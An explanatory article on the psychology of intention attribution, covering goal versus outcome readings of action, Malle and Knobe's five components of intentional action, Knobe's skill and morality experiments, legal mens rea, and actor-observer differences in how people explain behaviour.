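# How People Attribute Intentions: Explaining Actions by Goals or by Outcomes

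## What does it mean to read an action by its goal or by its outcome?

People who watch someone act usually decide at once what the action was for and whether the person did it on purpose. These judgments are part of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by goals, beliefs, desires and intentions. Psychologists can study this practice without settling whether its explanations are true. For example, *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) examines how people tell desires from intentions and use the two ideas to understand each other's behaviour, without asking what desires and intentions really are.

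An observer can see someone move and things change around them, but has to infer the purpose. There are broadly two ways to do this. In a teleological reading, the observer asks what goal the movement would have been a sensible way to achieve, given the obstacles and the options. In an outcome-based reading, the observer infers the purpose from what happened afterward. The two readings usually agree, since people who cross a room or open a door generally get what they want, so the research relies on cases where they disagree.

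### The hedge, the gate and the cat

A woman leaves her house, walks round a hedge and arrives at the garden gate. A cat that was sleeping there runs off.

Suppose a woman walks to a gate and wakes a cat, which runs away. Her goal is the state of affairs her walk is directed at, which is being at the gate. She would have had the same goal if she had tripped on the path and never arrived. The outcome is whatever the walk brought about, so it includes the cat running away as well as her arrival. If she foresaw that the cat would run away but was not aiming for that, it is a side effect. If she had no idea the cat was there, it is an accident. *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015) makes the same distinction between intended, foreseen and accidental events, and describes a plan as what connects an action to the outcome a person wants from it.

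Both a desire and an intention explain the walk, and ordinary speakers distinguish between them. People can desire anything, including world peace or another person's victory, but they intend only their own actions or events that their actions directly control. Malle and Knobe add that desires are typically inputs to a person's reasoning, while intentions are its results, and that an intention carries a commitment that a desire lacks. For example, someone can want to scream at her boss but have firmly decided not to.

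They tested the first two claims by looking at how people use verbs. In a sample from American newspapers and magazines, the content of *intend*, *plan* and *decide* referred to the agent in 98 per cent of cases, against 63 per cent for *want*, *wish* and *hope*. They also gave students sentences with the verb missing. For "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight", 94 per cent chose a verb of desire. When "you" was left out, so that the speaker was talking about her own return, 82 per cent chose a verb of intention. Reasoning also affected the choice. When buying risky stock followed from a character's need for money, 89 per cent of students chose an intention verb, but when she was still worrying about the loss, 71 per cent chose a desire verb. These results are evidence about English verbs, and about the underlying concepts only to the extent that verb choice reflects them. They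 do fit the example, in which the woman intends to walk to the gate and may also want the post to have come, though she cannot intend it to have come.

One word causes regular confusion. In the psychology of action "intentional" means "on purpose". Philosophers use "intentionality" for something much wider, the power of a mental state to be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* credits the modern idea to Franz Brentano, who in the late nineteenth century held that such directedness is the mark of everything mental. The woman's belief that the gate is shut has intentionality in his sense, because it is about the gate, and so would a hatred of cats. Neither is an intention. To make matters worse, some psychologists use the philosophers' noun for the everyday idea. When Malle (2005), in *Three Puzzles of Mindreading*, writes of infants detecting "intentionality",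 he means that they pick up signs of an action done on purpose, such as the smoothness that separates walking downstairs from falling down them. (The adult concept of acting on purpose has further parts, among them a belief that the action will lead to the outcome.)

### Two readings of one walk

A woman walks from her house to the gate by the shortest route, which goes round a hedge. On a teleological reading, the detour is the best available means of reaching the gate. The developmental psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007) argue in *'Obsessed with goals'* that an outcome counts as the goal only if it justifies the action in that situation, assuming that people pursue their goals by the most efficient means available. The reading therefore also predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. If the hedge is removed, the woman should walk straight to the gate.

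Another observer might have learned only a link between the woman's detour and the events that followed it. Csibra and Gergely call such a link an action-effect association. It rests on a different assumption, that an agent will bring about the same effect in the same way as before, so this observer predicts the same detour even when the hedge is gone. The observer also cannot tell what the walk was for, because both the woman's arrival and the cat's flight followed it, and the association gives no reason to prefer either as the goal. Csibra and Gergely give the example of a man running for a bus. Running usually makes people sweat, so an observer who relied only on associations could equally conclude that he is running in order to sweat.

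The teleological reading also has difficulty ruling out the cat as the woman's goal, because the cat was at the gate and going round the hedge was the shortest way to it too. She could have scared the cat more easily by clapping her hands on the doorstep, which counts against the idea that scaring it was her goal. But an observer needs to know something about cats to reason like this, and Csibra and Gergely accept that an observer who knows too little about the agent or the situation will settle on the wrong goal.

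Associating actions with their usual effects often works well, because much of what people do is routine and recalling the usual effect is quicker than searching for a goal that would justify the action. For example, a woman who has walked around the same hedge for twenty years may well keep taking the detour the week after the hedge is removed, as an observer relying on association would expect.

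### Three meanings of "outcome-based"

Writers on this subject use "reading by outcomes" for at least three different things. Suppose a cat runs into the road and a car hits it.

A neighbour who has seen the woman's walk end in a fleeing cat every morning for a month might infer her goal from this usual effect and conclude that she walks in order to chase the cat. Another neighbour, who saw the walk once and then heard about the car, might infer her state of mind from how things turned out and decide that she must have known the cat was there, or at least should have. This inference probably stems partly from hindsight bias, which *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* describes as the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. A third neighbour might accept that the woman neither knew the cat was there nor meant any harm, but still judge her by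 the harm caused, blaming her more than if the cat had merely moved to the wall.

Each of these needs a different kind of evidence. To find out whether people infer goals from usual effects, a researcher has to show them an action with its effect, change the situation, and record what they expect next. To find out whether people infer a state of mind from the outcome, the researcher has to give the same account of the walk two different endings and ask what the woman knew or wanted. To find out whether the harm itself affects blame, the researcher has to keep what she knew and wanted the same, vary the harm, and ask about blame or punishment. Even then, harsher blame is hard to interpret, because readers may have revised their view of her mind after learning what happened to the cat. Researchers can't tell whether this happened if they ask only about blame.

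Reading an action by its outcome is closely related to outcome bias, which *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* defines as letting the result of a decision affect the assessment of how good the decision was, when only the information the person had, or failed to get, should count. A lottery winner, for example, was lucky but still made a poor bet. Blaming someone more for a worse harm is less clearly an error of this sort, since blame may serve purposes other than judging decisions.

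Some papers also use the terms for one reading to describe the other. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) calls the teleological, or goal-based, reading "outcome-based" because it explains an action by a state that follows it rather than by a prior cause. *Means to an end* uses "teleological bias" for a readiness to assume that an outcome was intended, which is a form of outcome-based reading.

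### Heider and Dennett

The distinction between what people do on purpose and what they cause unintentionally was central to the work of Fritz Heider, an Austrian-born psychologist whose *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958) laid the foundation for much of the later research. Heider used the term personal causality for cases where a person "causes x intentionally" (quoted in Malle and Ickes, 2000, *Fritz Heider*). He called everything else impersonal causality, including effects that people contribute to without intending them. The woman's arrival at the gate is an example of personal causality, while the cat's flight, if she did not mean it, is impersonal, although she certainly caused it.

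According to Malle and Ickes, later psychologists turned Heider's distinction between personal and impersonal causality into one between causes in the person, such as character traits, and causes in the situation. The two distinctions can easily classify the same event differently. If the woman woke the cat because she is clumsy, the later scheme counts the event as personal because the cause lies in her, but Heider counts it as impersonal because she did not intend it. Malle and Ickes grant that Heider invited the mistake by sometimes tying impersonal causality to the environment. Heider also distinguished explaining why someone succeeded or failed from explaining why they acted at all, and only the second kind of explanation requires a motive.

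The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes a strategy for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and working out what it would be rational for the system to do, given those beliefs and desires. It doesn't matter whether the system "really" has them. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that the test is whether treating the system this way predicts its behaviour successfully and efficiently, as it does for a good chess computer.

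The intentional stance and a bare teleological reading lead to different predictions when the woman in the garden is mistaken. Suppose the gardener removed the hedge that afternoon, it is now dark, and nobody has told her. An observer who considers only the real garden expects her to walk straight to the gate. An observer who takes the intentional stance expects her to walk around where the hedge was, because she believes it is still there and going around it would be efficient. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, hold that observers need to consider beliefs only in cases like this one, and can otherwise judge efficiency against the world as it is.

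### How researchers test the readings

Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a typical experiment, an infant watches one event repeatedly, either until looking drops off (habituation) or for a fixed number of trials. The infant then sees two test events, one that fits the expectation the researchers are testing and one that violates it. A trial ends when the infant looks away, usually for two seconds. Researchers take longer looking at the violation as a sign that the infant expected something else.

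The hedge story is based on an experiment with one-year-olds in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995). In the version that Csibra and Gergely describe, a small circle on a screen repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took the straight path. Because the jump was familiar and the straight path was new, infants who simply liked novelty, or who had merely linked jumping with arriving, should have looked longer at the straight path. Still, a jump over empty space might look odd in its own right, so experimenters add control conditions.

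Researchers disagree about how far to trust looking times. Markus Paulus argued in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (2022) that the method depends on too many questionable assumptions. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports a disappointing result for an alternative measure, pupil response, at 9 to 10 months. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, instead treat longer looking, with proper controls, as good evidence that infants hold the expectation being tested, though they acknowledge that their review is not neutral.

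*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a standardised difference of 0.29. Visual novelty had a similar effect, 0.24, but the two effects did not vary with the same conditions. Habituation was associated with a larger novelty effect but no change in the effect of unexpected events, which was smaller in studies of older infants. This suggests that a preference for novelty does not fully explain why infants look longer at unexpected events.

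That reasonably answers the objection that novelty explains everything, but it is less convincing against the objection that the results are noise. The studies averaged only 25 infants each, and one of two tests for publication bias was positive, so the true effect may be smaller. The pooled studies also include both agents and falling or floating objects, so the effect of 0.29 does not measure how strongly infants expect efficient action in particular.

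The standard tool for studying adults is a short written story in four versions. In the best-known story, which *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* gives in full, Grace and a friend are visiting a chemical plant. Grace makes the friend a coffee and puts a white powder in it.

| | The powder is sugar; the friend is fine | The powder is poison; the friend dies |
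|---|---|---|
| **Grace thinks it is sugar** | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| **Grace thinks it is poison** | Attempted harm | Intended harm |

Participants rate how permissible Grace's act was, or how much blame or punishment she deserves. Researchers compare accidental harm with the neutral act to isolate the effect of a bad outcome, and attempted harm with the neutral act to isolate the effect of a bad intention. Ratings of punishment depend more on the outcome than ratings of wrongness do. The effect of the outcome also depends on whether participants see more than one version of a story. *Moral luck in investment contexts* cites work by Kneer and Machery in which most people who judged a lucky and an unlucky version side by side rated them as morally equal, whereas the outcome did affect the ratings of people who saw only one version.

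Cushman calls the grid's simplicity both its great virtue and its gravest flaw, because "intent" lumps together beliefs, desires and plans. Grace's story varies only what she believes about the powder, so readers have to supply a reason why she would want to poison a friend. The grid also has no cell for side effects or for negligence, where Grace means no harm but should have read the label. And readers learn Grace's belief directly from the story, whereas an infant watching a circle jump has to work out the goal from the movement.

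## When do people call an action intentional?

Psychologists and philosophers had long disagreed about what makes an action intentional, and mostly relied on their own intuitions. Heider's account included desire and intention but not belief, while others included desire and belief but not intention. In *The Folk Concept of Intentionality* (1997), Malle and Knobe asked students. Malle summarises the findings in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (1997). People consider an action intentional if the agent has a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to perform the action, the skill to perform it, and awareness of performing it.

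### How the five parts fit together

The five parts form a chain. The agent forms an intention from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and the intention then causes the act. Skill and awareness matter at this last step.

Suppose the woman in the garden wants the cat away from the gate. She thinks a noise will scare it off, decides to throw a pebble at the gate, throws well enough to hit it, and knows what she is doing. If the noise wakes the cat, she has woken it intentionally. If she throws the pebble to scare a magpie and has no wish to disturb the cat, waking it is a side effect. If she would like the cat gone but has no idea that it is at the gate, she wakes it by luck. She lacks the desire in the first of these two cases and the belief in the second, and people attribute an intention only when both are present.

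A person can have the desire and the belief without the intention. The woman may still be making up her mind when the pebble slips from her hand and hits the gate. Awareness is missing if she has decided to throw the pebble but takes a phone call and tosses it at the gate without noticing. Malle and Knobe define awareness as knowing that one is carrying out the intention, so strictly it is also missing whenever the intention is. Skill is missing if she throws wildly and the pebble bounces off a tree onto the gate. On the five-part model, she did not wake the cat intentionally in any of these cases, although she intended to in the last two.

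An intention also has to cause the act, not just precede it. Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Judging Mens Rea*, gave 72 students a story about Joan Edmonds, who decides to annoy a colleague by ringing him at home at six in the morning. In one version she does so. In the other she dials her mother's number, and a switchboard error connects her to the colleague, who is just as annoyed. On a scale from 0 to 7, students rated her blame for the call 5.7 when she made it intentionally and 1.5 when she reached him by accident. They rated her blame for intending to call about the same in both versions, at 5.3 and 4.9. The students rated blame, not intentionality, but they judged her intention separately from her act.

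### The evidence for the five parts

Malle and Knobe first tested whether people share a concept of intentional action. Students read descriptions of 20 behaviours and rated how intentional each was, from 0 to 7. About half first read a definition of an intentional act as one that the person had a reason for and chose to do. The ratings of any two students correlated at 0.64 on average. The definition had no effect on agreement, so students without it were presumably using a concept they already had. Malle and Nelson also report a reliability of 0.99, but that figure describes the whole group's pooled ratings and rises with the number of raters, so the correlation of 0.64 is a better guide to how far two people agree.

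Much of the agreement comes from clear cases. When people had to answer yes or no to whether the same behaviours were intentional, they largely agreed on 13, but on the other seven between 27 and 63 per cent said yes. Malle and Nelson reply that sharing a concept only means that people combine the evidence in the same way, and that they can still disagree about what the evidence is. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim of a shared concept harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any disagreement to an ambiguous behaviour.

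Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated this study twice, with 46 and then 817 participants. They preregistered both attempts, recording their plans in advance. They again found high agreement, and no evidence that the definition changed the ratings. People also gave higher ratings on average when they took the perspective of the person acting than when they took an observer's. This is compatible with high agreement because a correlation depends on how people rank the behaviours, not on how high they rate them overall. People may share one concept and still apply it more generously to their own behaviour, perhaps because they can more easily think of a reason for something they imagine doing themselves.

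The definition had no effect, but it was already close to what students thought, so it had little to change. Malle and Nelson suggest that legal definitions of intention may be equally ineffective with jurors, but testing this would require a definition that conflicts with ordinary usage.

Malle and Knobe tried to identify the parts of the concept by asking 159 students what it means to say that somebody performed an action intentionally. Twenty gave only synonyms, such as "on purpose". Among the rest, 51 per cent mentioned an intention to act, 39 per cent belief, 27 per cent desire and 23 per cent awareness. No student mentioned all four, and only 31 per cent mentioned two or more, so the researchers assembled the concept from many partial answers. Students who mentioned two distinguished between them. One wrote, "Someone gave thought to the action beforehand and chose to do it", which separates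 belief from intention.

Skill did not come up in these definitions, possibly because the students were thinking of social behaviour, in which people take skill for granted. Malle and Knobe therefore tested whether skill affects people's judgments. In a pilot study, 141 students read about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try. He then tries again and misses badly. Most students (77 per cent) agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, but only 16 per cent said he hit it intentionally the first time. When the novice instead hit it twice in a row, 55 per cent said the first hit was intentional. The second hit made him seem more skilled and less lucky.

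In the main experiment, 132 students read versions of a story in which David flips a coin to settle whether he and his friends will see a film, and it lands on tails. The versions varied whether David wanted to see the film, whether he had heard that tails meant going, and whether he could make a coin land the way he liked. When he had both the desire and the belief, 81 per cent said that he had tried to get tails, compared with 21 per cent when he had only the desire and 31 per cent when he had only the belief. Skill also affected whether students called the result intentional. When David had the desire and the belief but no skill, 3 per cent said that he had made the coin land on tails intentionally, compared with 76 per cent when he had all three.

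This is good evidence for the order of the chain, because people said David tried if he had the desire and the belief, but said he did it intentionally only if he also had the skill. It isn't evidence about awareness, because every version of the story implied that David was aware of what he was doing. The evidence for awareness comes from the definitions, and fewer than a quarter of students mentioned it there.

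### Telling an intention from a desire

People need some way to tell how far an agent has got along the chain from desire to intention. The verb studies described earlier indicate that they consider whether the object of the agent's mental state is the agent's own action and whether the agent reached that state by reasoning. Malle and Knobe suggest that people check the object first. If the woman wants her neighbour to move the cat, that is a desire, and they don't need to check anything else. If she wants to move it herself, they can ask whether she has thought about it, and in particular whether she is able to do it and whether she wants something else more.

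She may do all this thinking and remain undecided, so people also look for commitment. She is committed once she has made up her mind, whether or not she has promised anyone anything. Observers cannot see commitment directly, but they can see her make early investments (such as buying a concert ticket), give up alternatives, or risk her credibility by announcing her plan in public.

Malle and Knobe varied these signs in a sentence about a woman moving to Europe, again leaving out the verb. 84 per cent of people chose a verb of intention when they read that she had already given notice, 41 per cent when they read only that the move would be next year, and 15 per cent when they read that it was a childhood dream for "some day". The decline suggests that people infer commitment by degrees, although the sentences also became vaguer about the date.

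The distinction between wanting and intending affects how people criticise each other. A woman can want both to attend a lecture and to go running at three o'clock without being irrational. If she intends to do both, she has made a mistake, because she should have resolved the conflict by reasoning. Malle and Knobe also hypothesise that people argue with someone's intentions but give up arguing with their urges, which they leave for later research to test.

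Someone can intend to do something impossible, such as starting a car with a broken alternator, if she does not know it is impossible. If she knows the alternator is broken, observers will say only that she wished to start the car. People use the noun "intention" more loosely than the verb "intend." They say that someone bought a lottery ticket "with the intention of" winning the jackpot, but because she cannot control the draw, Malle and Knobe conclude that the phrase describes a desire.

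### Does skill matter when the act is wrong?

In *Intentional action in folk psychology*, Knobe (2003) challenged the skill requirement he had helped to establish. In his two stories, a man named Jake fires a rifle. In the first, he wants to win a contest and hits the bull's-eye. In the second, he wants to inherit money and kills his aunt with a shot through the heart. In one version of each story, Jake is an expert with a steady aim. In the other version, he is a poor shot whose hand slips, and the bullet goes wild but lands in the same place.

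Most people denied that the lucky Jake hit the bull's-eye intentionally, but most said that the lucky Jake killed his aunt intentionally. If people consider skill in a contest but largely ignore it in a murder, then the wrongness of an act affects whether they call it intentional. That would reverse the usual order, in which people decide whether an act was intentional before deciding how much to blame the agent. Researchers replicated the result in 2018.

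Malle's reply, *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, began by replicating Knobe's pattern again, with just over 300 students. The pattern held when students saw the skilled and lucky murders side by side, even though about 80 per cent of them recognised skill as the main difference. It also held when they could answer "not sure", but it changed a good deal with the wording of the question. The table gives the share of people who said that Jake performed each act intentionally. Knobe's figures are as reported in *On Doing Things Intentionally* (Cova, Dupoux and Jacob, 2012).

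| Act in the question | Skilled shot | Lucky shot |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the bull's-eye (Knobe) | 79% | 28% |
| Killed his aunt (Knobe) | 95% | 76% |
| Hit the bull's-eye (Malle) | 90% | 30% |
| Killed his aunt (Malle) | 100% | 100% |
| Shot his aunt (Malle) | 90% | 84% |
| Hit his aunt's heart (Malle) | 95% | 49% |

Malle's preferred explanation is that the two tasks differ in how specific they are. A marksman can hit a bull's-eye in only one way, but he can kill someone by hitting her head, her throat or her lungs. So a man who only wants his aunt dead has done what he intended even if the bullet took an odd route. When the question is whether he hit her heart intentionally, the task is as specific as hitting the bull's-eye, and skill matters again.

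The change of wording weakens Knobe's conclusion, but some of the effect remains: even for the heart, 49 per cent called the lucky shot intentional, compared with 30 per cent for the bull's-eye. The new question may also have changed more than the difficulty of the task. Readers who learn that Jake is an expert will probably assume that he was aiming at the heart. They have less reason to assume this of a poor shot, so their answers may partly reflect what they think he intended. Malle's group sizes are also uncertain, because he gives 73 readers for the aunt story in one place and 157 across its three wordings in another. Later experiments tested the main point more directly by making the neutral and immoral tasks equally difficult, and people then took skill into account in both.

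Another possibility is that people have two concepts of intentional action. According to Cova and colleagues' summary, Sousa and Holbrook distinguish a simple concept, which requires only that the agent carry out an intention, from a composite one, which also requires a reliable ability and an outcome that follows the agent's plan. On this proposal, blameworthy acts such as murder bring the simple concept to mind, so skill does not affect the judgement. This fits the shooting results, but by itself it does not explain why people also call some harmful side effects intentional, since neither concept covers an effect that the agent did not intend.

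The darts and coin studies don't settle whether skill is what matters, because an agent without skill also needs luck. Quillien, in *Luck and intentional action*, cites experiments that separate the two. Two people each want a pink gumball, operate a machine and get one. People are more willing to say that someone got the pink gumball intentionally if the machine contained mostly pink ones, although neither person used any skill. Quillien proposes that people ask whether the outcome happened because the agent wanted it. When success depends on luck, it is easy to imagine the agent wanting the same thing and failing, so the desire seems a weak cause. His experiments support this, since when people deny that a lucky outcome was intentional, they also tend to deny that it happened because of the agent's desire.

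Knobe's aunt fits this account if people see a stronger causal link when someone violates a moral norm, as other research suggests. But immorality may not fully explain these judgments. In a case that Quillien discusses, Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison, and it opens. People say that Joan killed Bill intentionally but tend to deny that she opened box eight intentionally, although each had a one in ten chance. The same difference between an end and the means to it appears in morally neutral stories. This supports Malle's suspicion that part of Knobe's effect came from comparing a broad aim with a narrow one.

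People also sometimes call a good outcome intentional when the agent achieved it by luck. In one story, a man prevents a nuclear explosion by guessing a ten-digit password, and people say that he prevented it intentionally. Quillien concedes that current models of causal judgment have difficulty with this case. He also cites a result about an excellent bowler who mistakes ordinary pins for stone ones and thinks he has almost no chance of knocking them down. He knocks them down, and most people say that he did so intentionally. The five-part model includes a belief that the action will lead to the outcome, but this result suggests that the belief can be very weak.

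### Comparing the folk concept with the guilty mind in law

Criminal lawyers call the mental element of a crime *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Malle and Nelson compared the folk concept of intentionality with the *mens rea* categories then in use, mostly American or English, and found the legal ones much less orderly. They cite a national commission that counted 78 different mental states in American federal statutes. Lawyers also use "intent" to mean both having decided to do something and doing it on purpose, which people ordinarily distinguish.

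In American law, crimes such as fraud require specific intent, which means that the defendant meant to break the law as well as to perform the act. Crimes as serious as assault require only general intent, which means that the act was voluntary. Malle and Nelson object that the standard for intention tends to loosen as the crime becomes more serious. They think this happens because legal writers mix up what the defendant had in mind with how much punishment he deserves.

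Malle and Nelson make the same complaint about transferred intent. If a man shoots at one person and accidentally kills another, American courts may treat his intention to kill the first as an intention to kill the second. Under the folk concept, he intended to kill only the first. Malle and Nelson would therefore charge him with attempting to murder one person and accidentally killing the other, and add up the sentences, which could still be severe.

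"Oblique intention", a term from Jeremy Bentham, covers consequences that a person foresees but does not want. Australian law, for example, counts a result as intended if the person is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. By that standard, a dentist intends her patient's pain. Malle and Nelson argue that ordinary people would disagree, because an intention requires a desire as well as a belief. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* partly supports them. When people can choose among several descriptions, they distinguish bringing about a side effect "knowingly" from doing so "intentionally", even for immoral acts. But when they can only answer yes or no, most people call some harmful side effects intentional, so the ordinary concept does not differ from the legal one quite as clearly as Malle and Nelson's argument requires.

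In the English case of *Hyam v. DPP* (1975), Mrs Hyam poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letter box and lit it, and the fire killed Mrs Booth's two daughters. She claimed that she had only wanted to frighten Mrs Booth into leaving town. Malle and Nelson conclude that she did not kill the girls intentionally under the folk concept of intentionality, and 16 of 20 groups of students who discussed a version of the case agreed. Malle and Nelson accept that she was highly blameworthy and that legislators may define murder to include such recklessness. But they object to calling it intention, because that treats her like someone who walks into a house and shoots two children.

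Malle and Nelson argue on practical grounds that legislators should keep the ordinary meaning of "intention" and invent new words for anything else, because jurors already have a concept of intention and will keep using it whatever the judge tells them. The legal scholar Nicola Lacey doubted that there was a settled ordinary meaning, pointing out that juries repeatedly ask judges what intention means. Malle and Nelson reply that people rarely ask this outside court, so the legal setting may be confusing jurors. Their ratings data only partly support this, because people divided so evenly on seven of the 20 behaviours.

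Malle and Nelson also worry that anger at a defendant will bias jurors toward seeing intention. They suggest having different people judge intention and blame, and note that some American murder trials already use one jury to determine intent and another to decide on the death penalty. They tried this with 14 people, using stories about a man who hits a target once and then misses 200 times. Seven people rated how intentional the hit was, and their ratings were almost the same for a bull's-eye (2.3 out of 7) and a chained horse (2.4). The other seven rated blame, and blamed the man much more for hitting the horse (4.4) than the bull's-eye (1.6). The pilot had too few participants to establish that the method works.

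## How do people explain an action they take to be intentional?

People explain behaviour differently depending on whether they think it is intentional. If the woman in the garden slips, they look for a cause, such as ice on the path, just as they would for a fallen branch. If she walks round the hedge on purpose, they usually want to know her reasons. Malle bases his folk-conceptual theory of explanation on this difference. In *Folk Theory of Mind* (2003), he adds that the same distinction helps determine which events people wonder about.

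### One walk, explained in every way

Suppose a neighbour asks why the woman walked round the hedge. The table lists some possible answers and the label that attribution theory, an older account, would give each one based on its wording.

| Type of explanation | Example | Older label |
|---|---|---|
| Desire reason | She went round because she wanted to get to the gate. | Person |
| Belief reason | She went round because the hedge was too thick to push through. | Situation |
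| Valuing reason | She went round because she enjoys the walk. | Person |
| Causal history of reasons (character) | She went round because she is a cautious person. | Person |
| Causal history of reasons (culture) | She went round because that is the custom in her village. | Situation |
| Enabling factor | She managed to get round because the snow had melted. | Situation |
| Cause (of unintentional behaviour) | She slipped because the path was icy. | Situation |

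Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, define a reason as the content of a mental state, usually a belief or a desire, in light of which the agent decided to act. Someone who gives a reason assumes that the agent had it in mind. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room, but that she didn't know he had. The speaker also assumes that the reason made the action rational, as wanting to reach the gate makes it rational to go round the hedge.

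A causal history explains where the agent's reasons came from, and requires neither assumption. The woman's caution may well have led her to go round, but she need not have thought, "I am cautious, so I should go round." Upbringing and unconscious motives can influence actions in the same way. An enabling factor explains how she managed to do what she intended, so it suits a question like "How did she get round in this weather?" better than a question about why she set out.

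The same words can give a reason in one sentence and a cause in another. "Because she wanted to do well" gives Anne's reason when it explains why she studied all night, but only a cause when it explains why she was nervous about her results, since she did not choose to be nervous.

Malle turned these distinctions into a coding scheme, F.Ex, for classifying explanations people give in their own words. Coders decide whether the speaker takes the behaviour to be intentional, which type of explanation the speaker gives, and, if it is a reason, whether it includes a mental verb. Some of these decisions require a guess about what the speaker meant. For example, the village custom belongs to the causal history if the woman followed it without thinking, but it is a belief reason if she considered it. Two coders therefore usually work independently, and the researchers check how often they agree.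 Researchers have since applied the scheme to explanations of what robots do.

### What the mental verb adds

"To get to the gate" and "because she wanted to get to the gate" give the same reason. Malle and his colleagues call the version with "wanted" marked and the version without it unmarked, and they treat both as the same hypothesis about why she acted. On this theory, a neighbour who says only "to get to the gate" still attributes a desire to her. When the reason is a desire, "wanted" adds very little in English because the two forms are so similar.

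When people explain an action by a belief, including or omitting a verb such as "thought" can suggest whether the speaker shares that belief. Someone who says that a woman turned on the sprinkler "because the plants were dry" seems to agree that they were dry, while someone who says "because she thought the plants were dry" leaves open whether they were. People explaining their own actions have less need for the verb, because when they acted they were thinking about the dry plants, not about their own belief.

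*Beliefs as inner causes* (Curry, 2018) disputes the common assumption that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. Curry argues that evidence from experiments by Malle and others fits the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that people treat beliefs as patterns in how someone lives, which put the behaviour in context. If he is right, someone who says "she thought the hedge was too thick" is not describing an event in the woman's head that made her start walking. Coders could still classify the sentence as a belief reason, but they could not conclude from it that the speaker thinks of beliefs as inner causes.

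### What the person–situation contrast loses

Attribution theory relies on a contrast between person and situation that later psychologists derived from Heider's distinction. Malle (2003), in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations*, objects that psychologists use "attribution" both for explaining behaviour and for inferring a character trait from it, which are separate activities. The neighbour can explain the walk without judging the woman's character, and can decide that she is cautious without wondering why she took this walk.

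Malle mainly objects that the contrast between person and situation hides whether the speaker is describing the agent's own reasoning. If a man yells at a boy, "because the boy broke the window" and "because it was so hot outside" both count as situation explanations. But the man knew about the window and yelled for that reason, whereas the heat probably just made him irritable. The contrast also depends on wording. If the neighbour says that the woman "thought the hedge was too thick", the explanation mentions the person, but if he leaves out "she thought", it mentions only the situation, even though the reason is the same.

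The person category also mixes different kinds of explanation. Knobe and Malle discuss a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. An explanation that gives her reason and one that cites a trait of hers would both count as person explanations, but she was probably not aware of the trait when she decided to punish him. Knobe and Malle conclude that "person attributions" are of no use for studying how people explain their own behaviour differently from other people's.

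Malle largely agrees with attribution theory about unintentional behaviour. People explain a slip or a bad mood by citing causes, which researchers can usefully classify as internal or external, or as stable or temporary. Malle and his colleagues accept that these classifications have helped predict how people respond to outcomes.

### Do people explain their own actions differently?

The best-known claim of attribution theory is that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by stable dispositions. Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed this actor–observer asymmetry in 1972, and textbooks came to treat it as firmly established. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies from 113 articles, Malle found an average effect between -0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the measure and the statistical model. Correcting for possible publication bias reduced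 it to zero. The asymmetry appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones.

Malle and his colleagues expected three other differences. They predicted that people would give more reasons and fewer causal histories for their own actions than for other people's, because they can remember what they had in mind and usually want to appear rational. They also predicted that people would cite relatively more beliefs for their own actions and relatively more desires for other people's, because an observer can often guess from general knowledge what someone wants, but not how she saw her options. Finally, they expected people to leave out phrases such as "I thought" when citing their own beliefs.

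The researchers tested these predictions and the older ones on the same explanations, in six studies with American students. In the first, students recalled the last time they had tried to explain their own behaviour and someone else's. Students might have picked different kinds of behaviour for themselves and for others, so the researchers next supplied a list of behaviours, including telling a lie and giving to charity. They also recorded pairs of students talking and picked out the explanations that came up unprompted. In two studies with matched pairs, one student told a story and then explained some of the behaviour in it, and another listened to a recording of the story and explained the same behaviour.

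The table gives the standardised differences, which are positive where the result went in the predicted direction. The last row adds three more studies from the same laboratory, for a total of more than 1,300 people and 8,000 explanations.

| Source of the explanations | Reasons over causal histories | Beliefs over desires | Belief verb left out | Situation over person | Fewer traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
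| Recalled episodes (139 students) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Listed behaviours (221) | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Conversations (76) | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Surprising or puzzling actions (398) | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Personal conflicts (46 pairs) | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.00 | -0.29 |
| Personal stories (15 pairs) | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.42 | -0.05 | -0.43 |
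| All studies pooled | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The three new differences went in the predicted direction every time, although the difference in belief verbs was not statistically significant in the two studies with matched pairs. The difference between person and situation explanations was significant only once, and the results for traits varied so much that the pooled figure is close to zero. Traits made up only 5 per cent of all explanations, whereas about two thirds referred to mental states.

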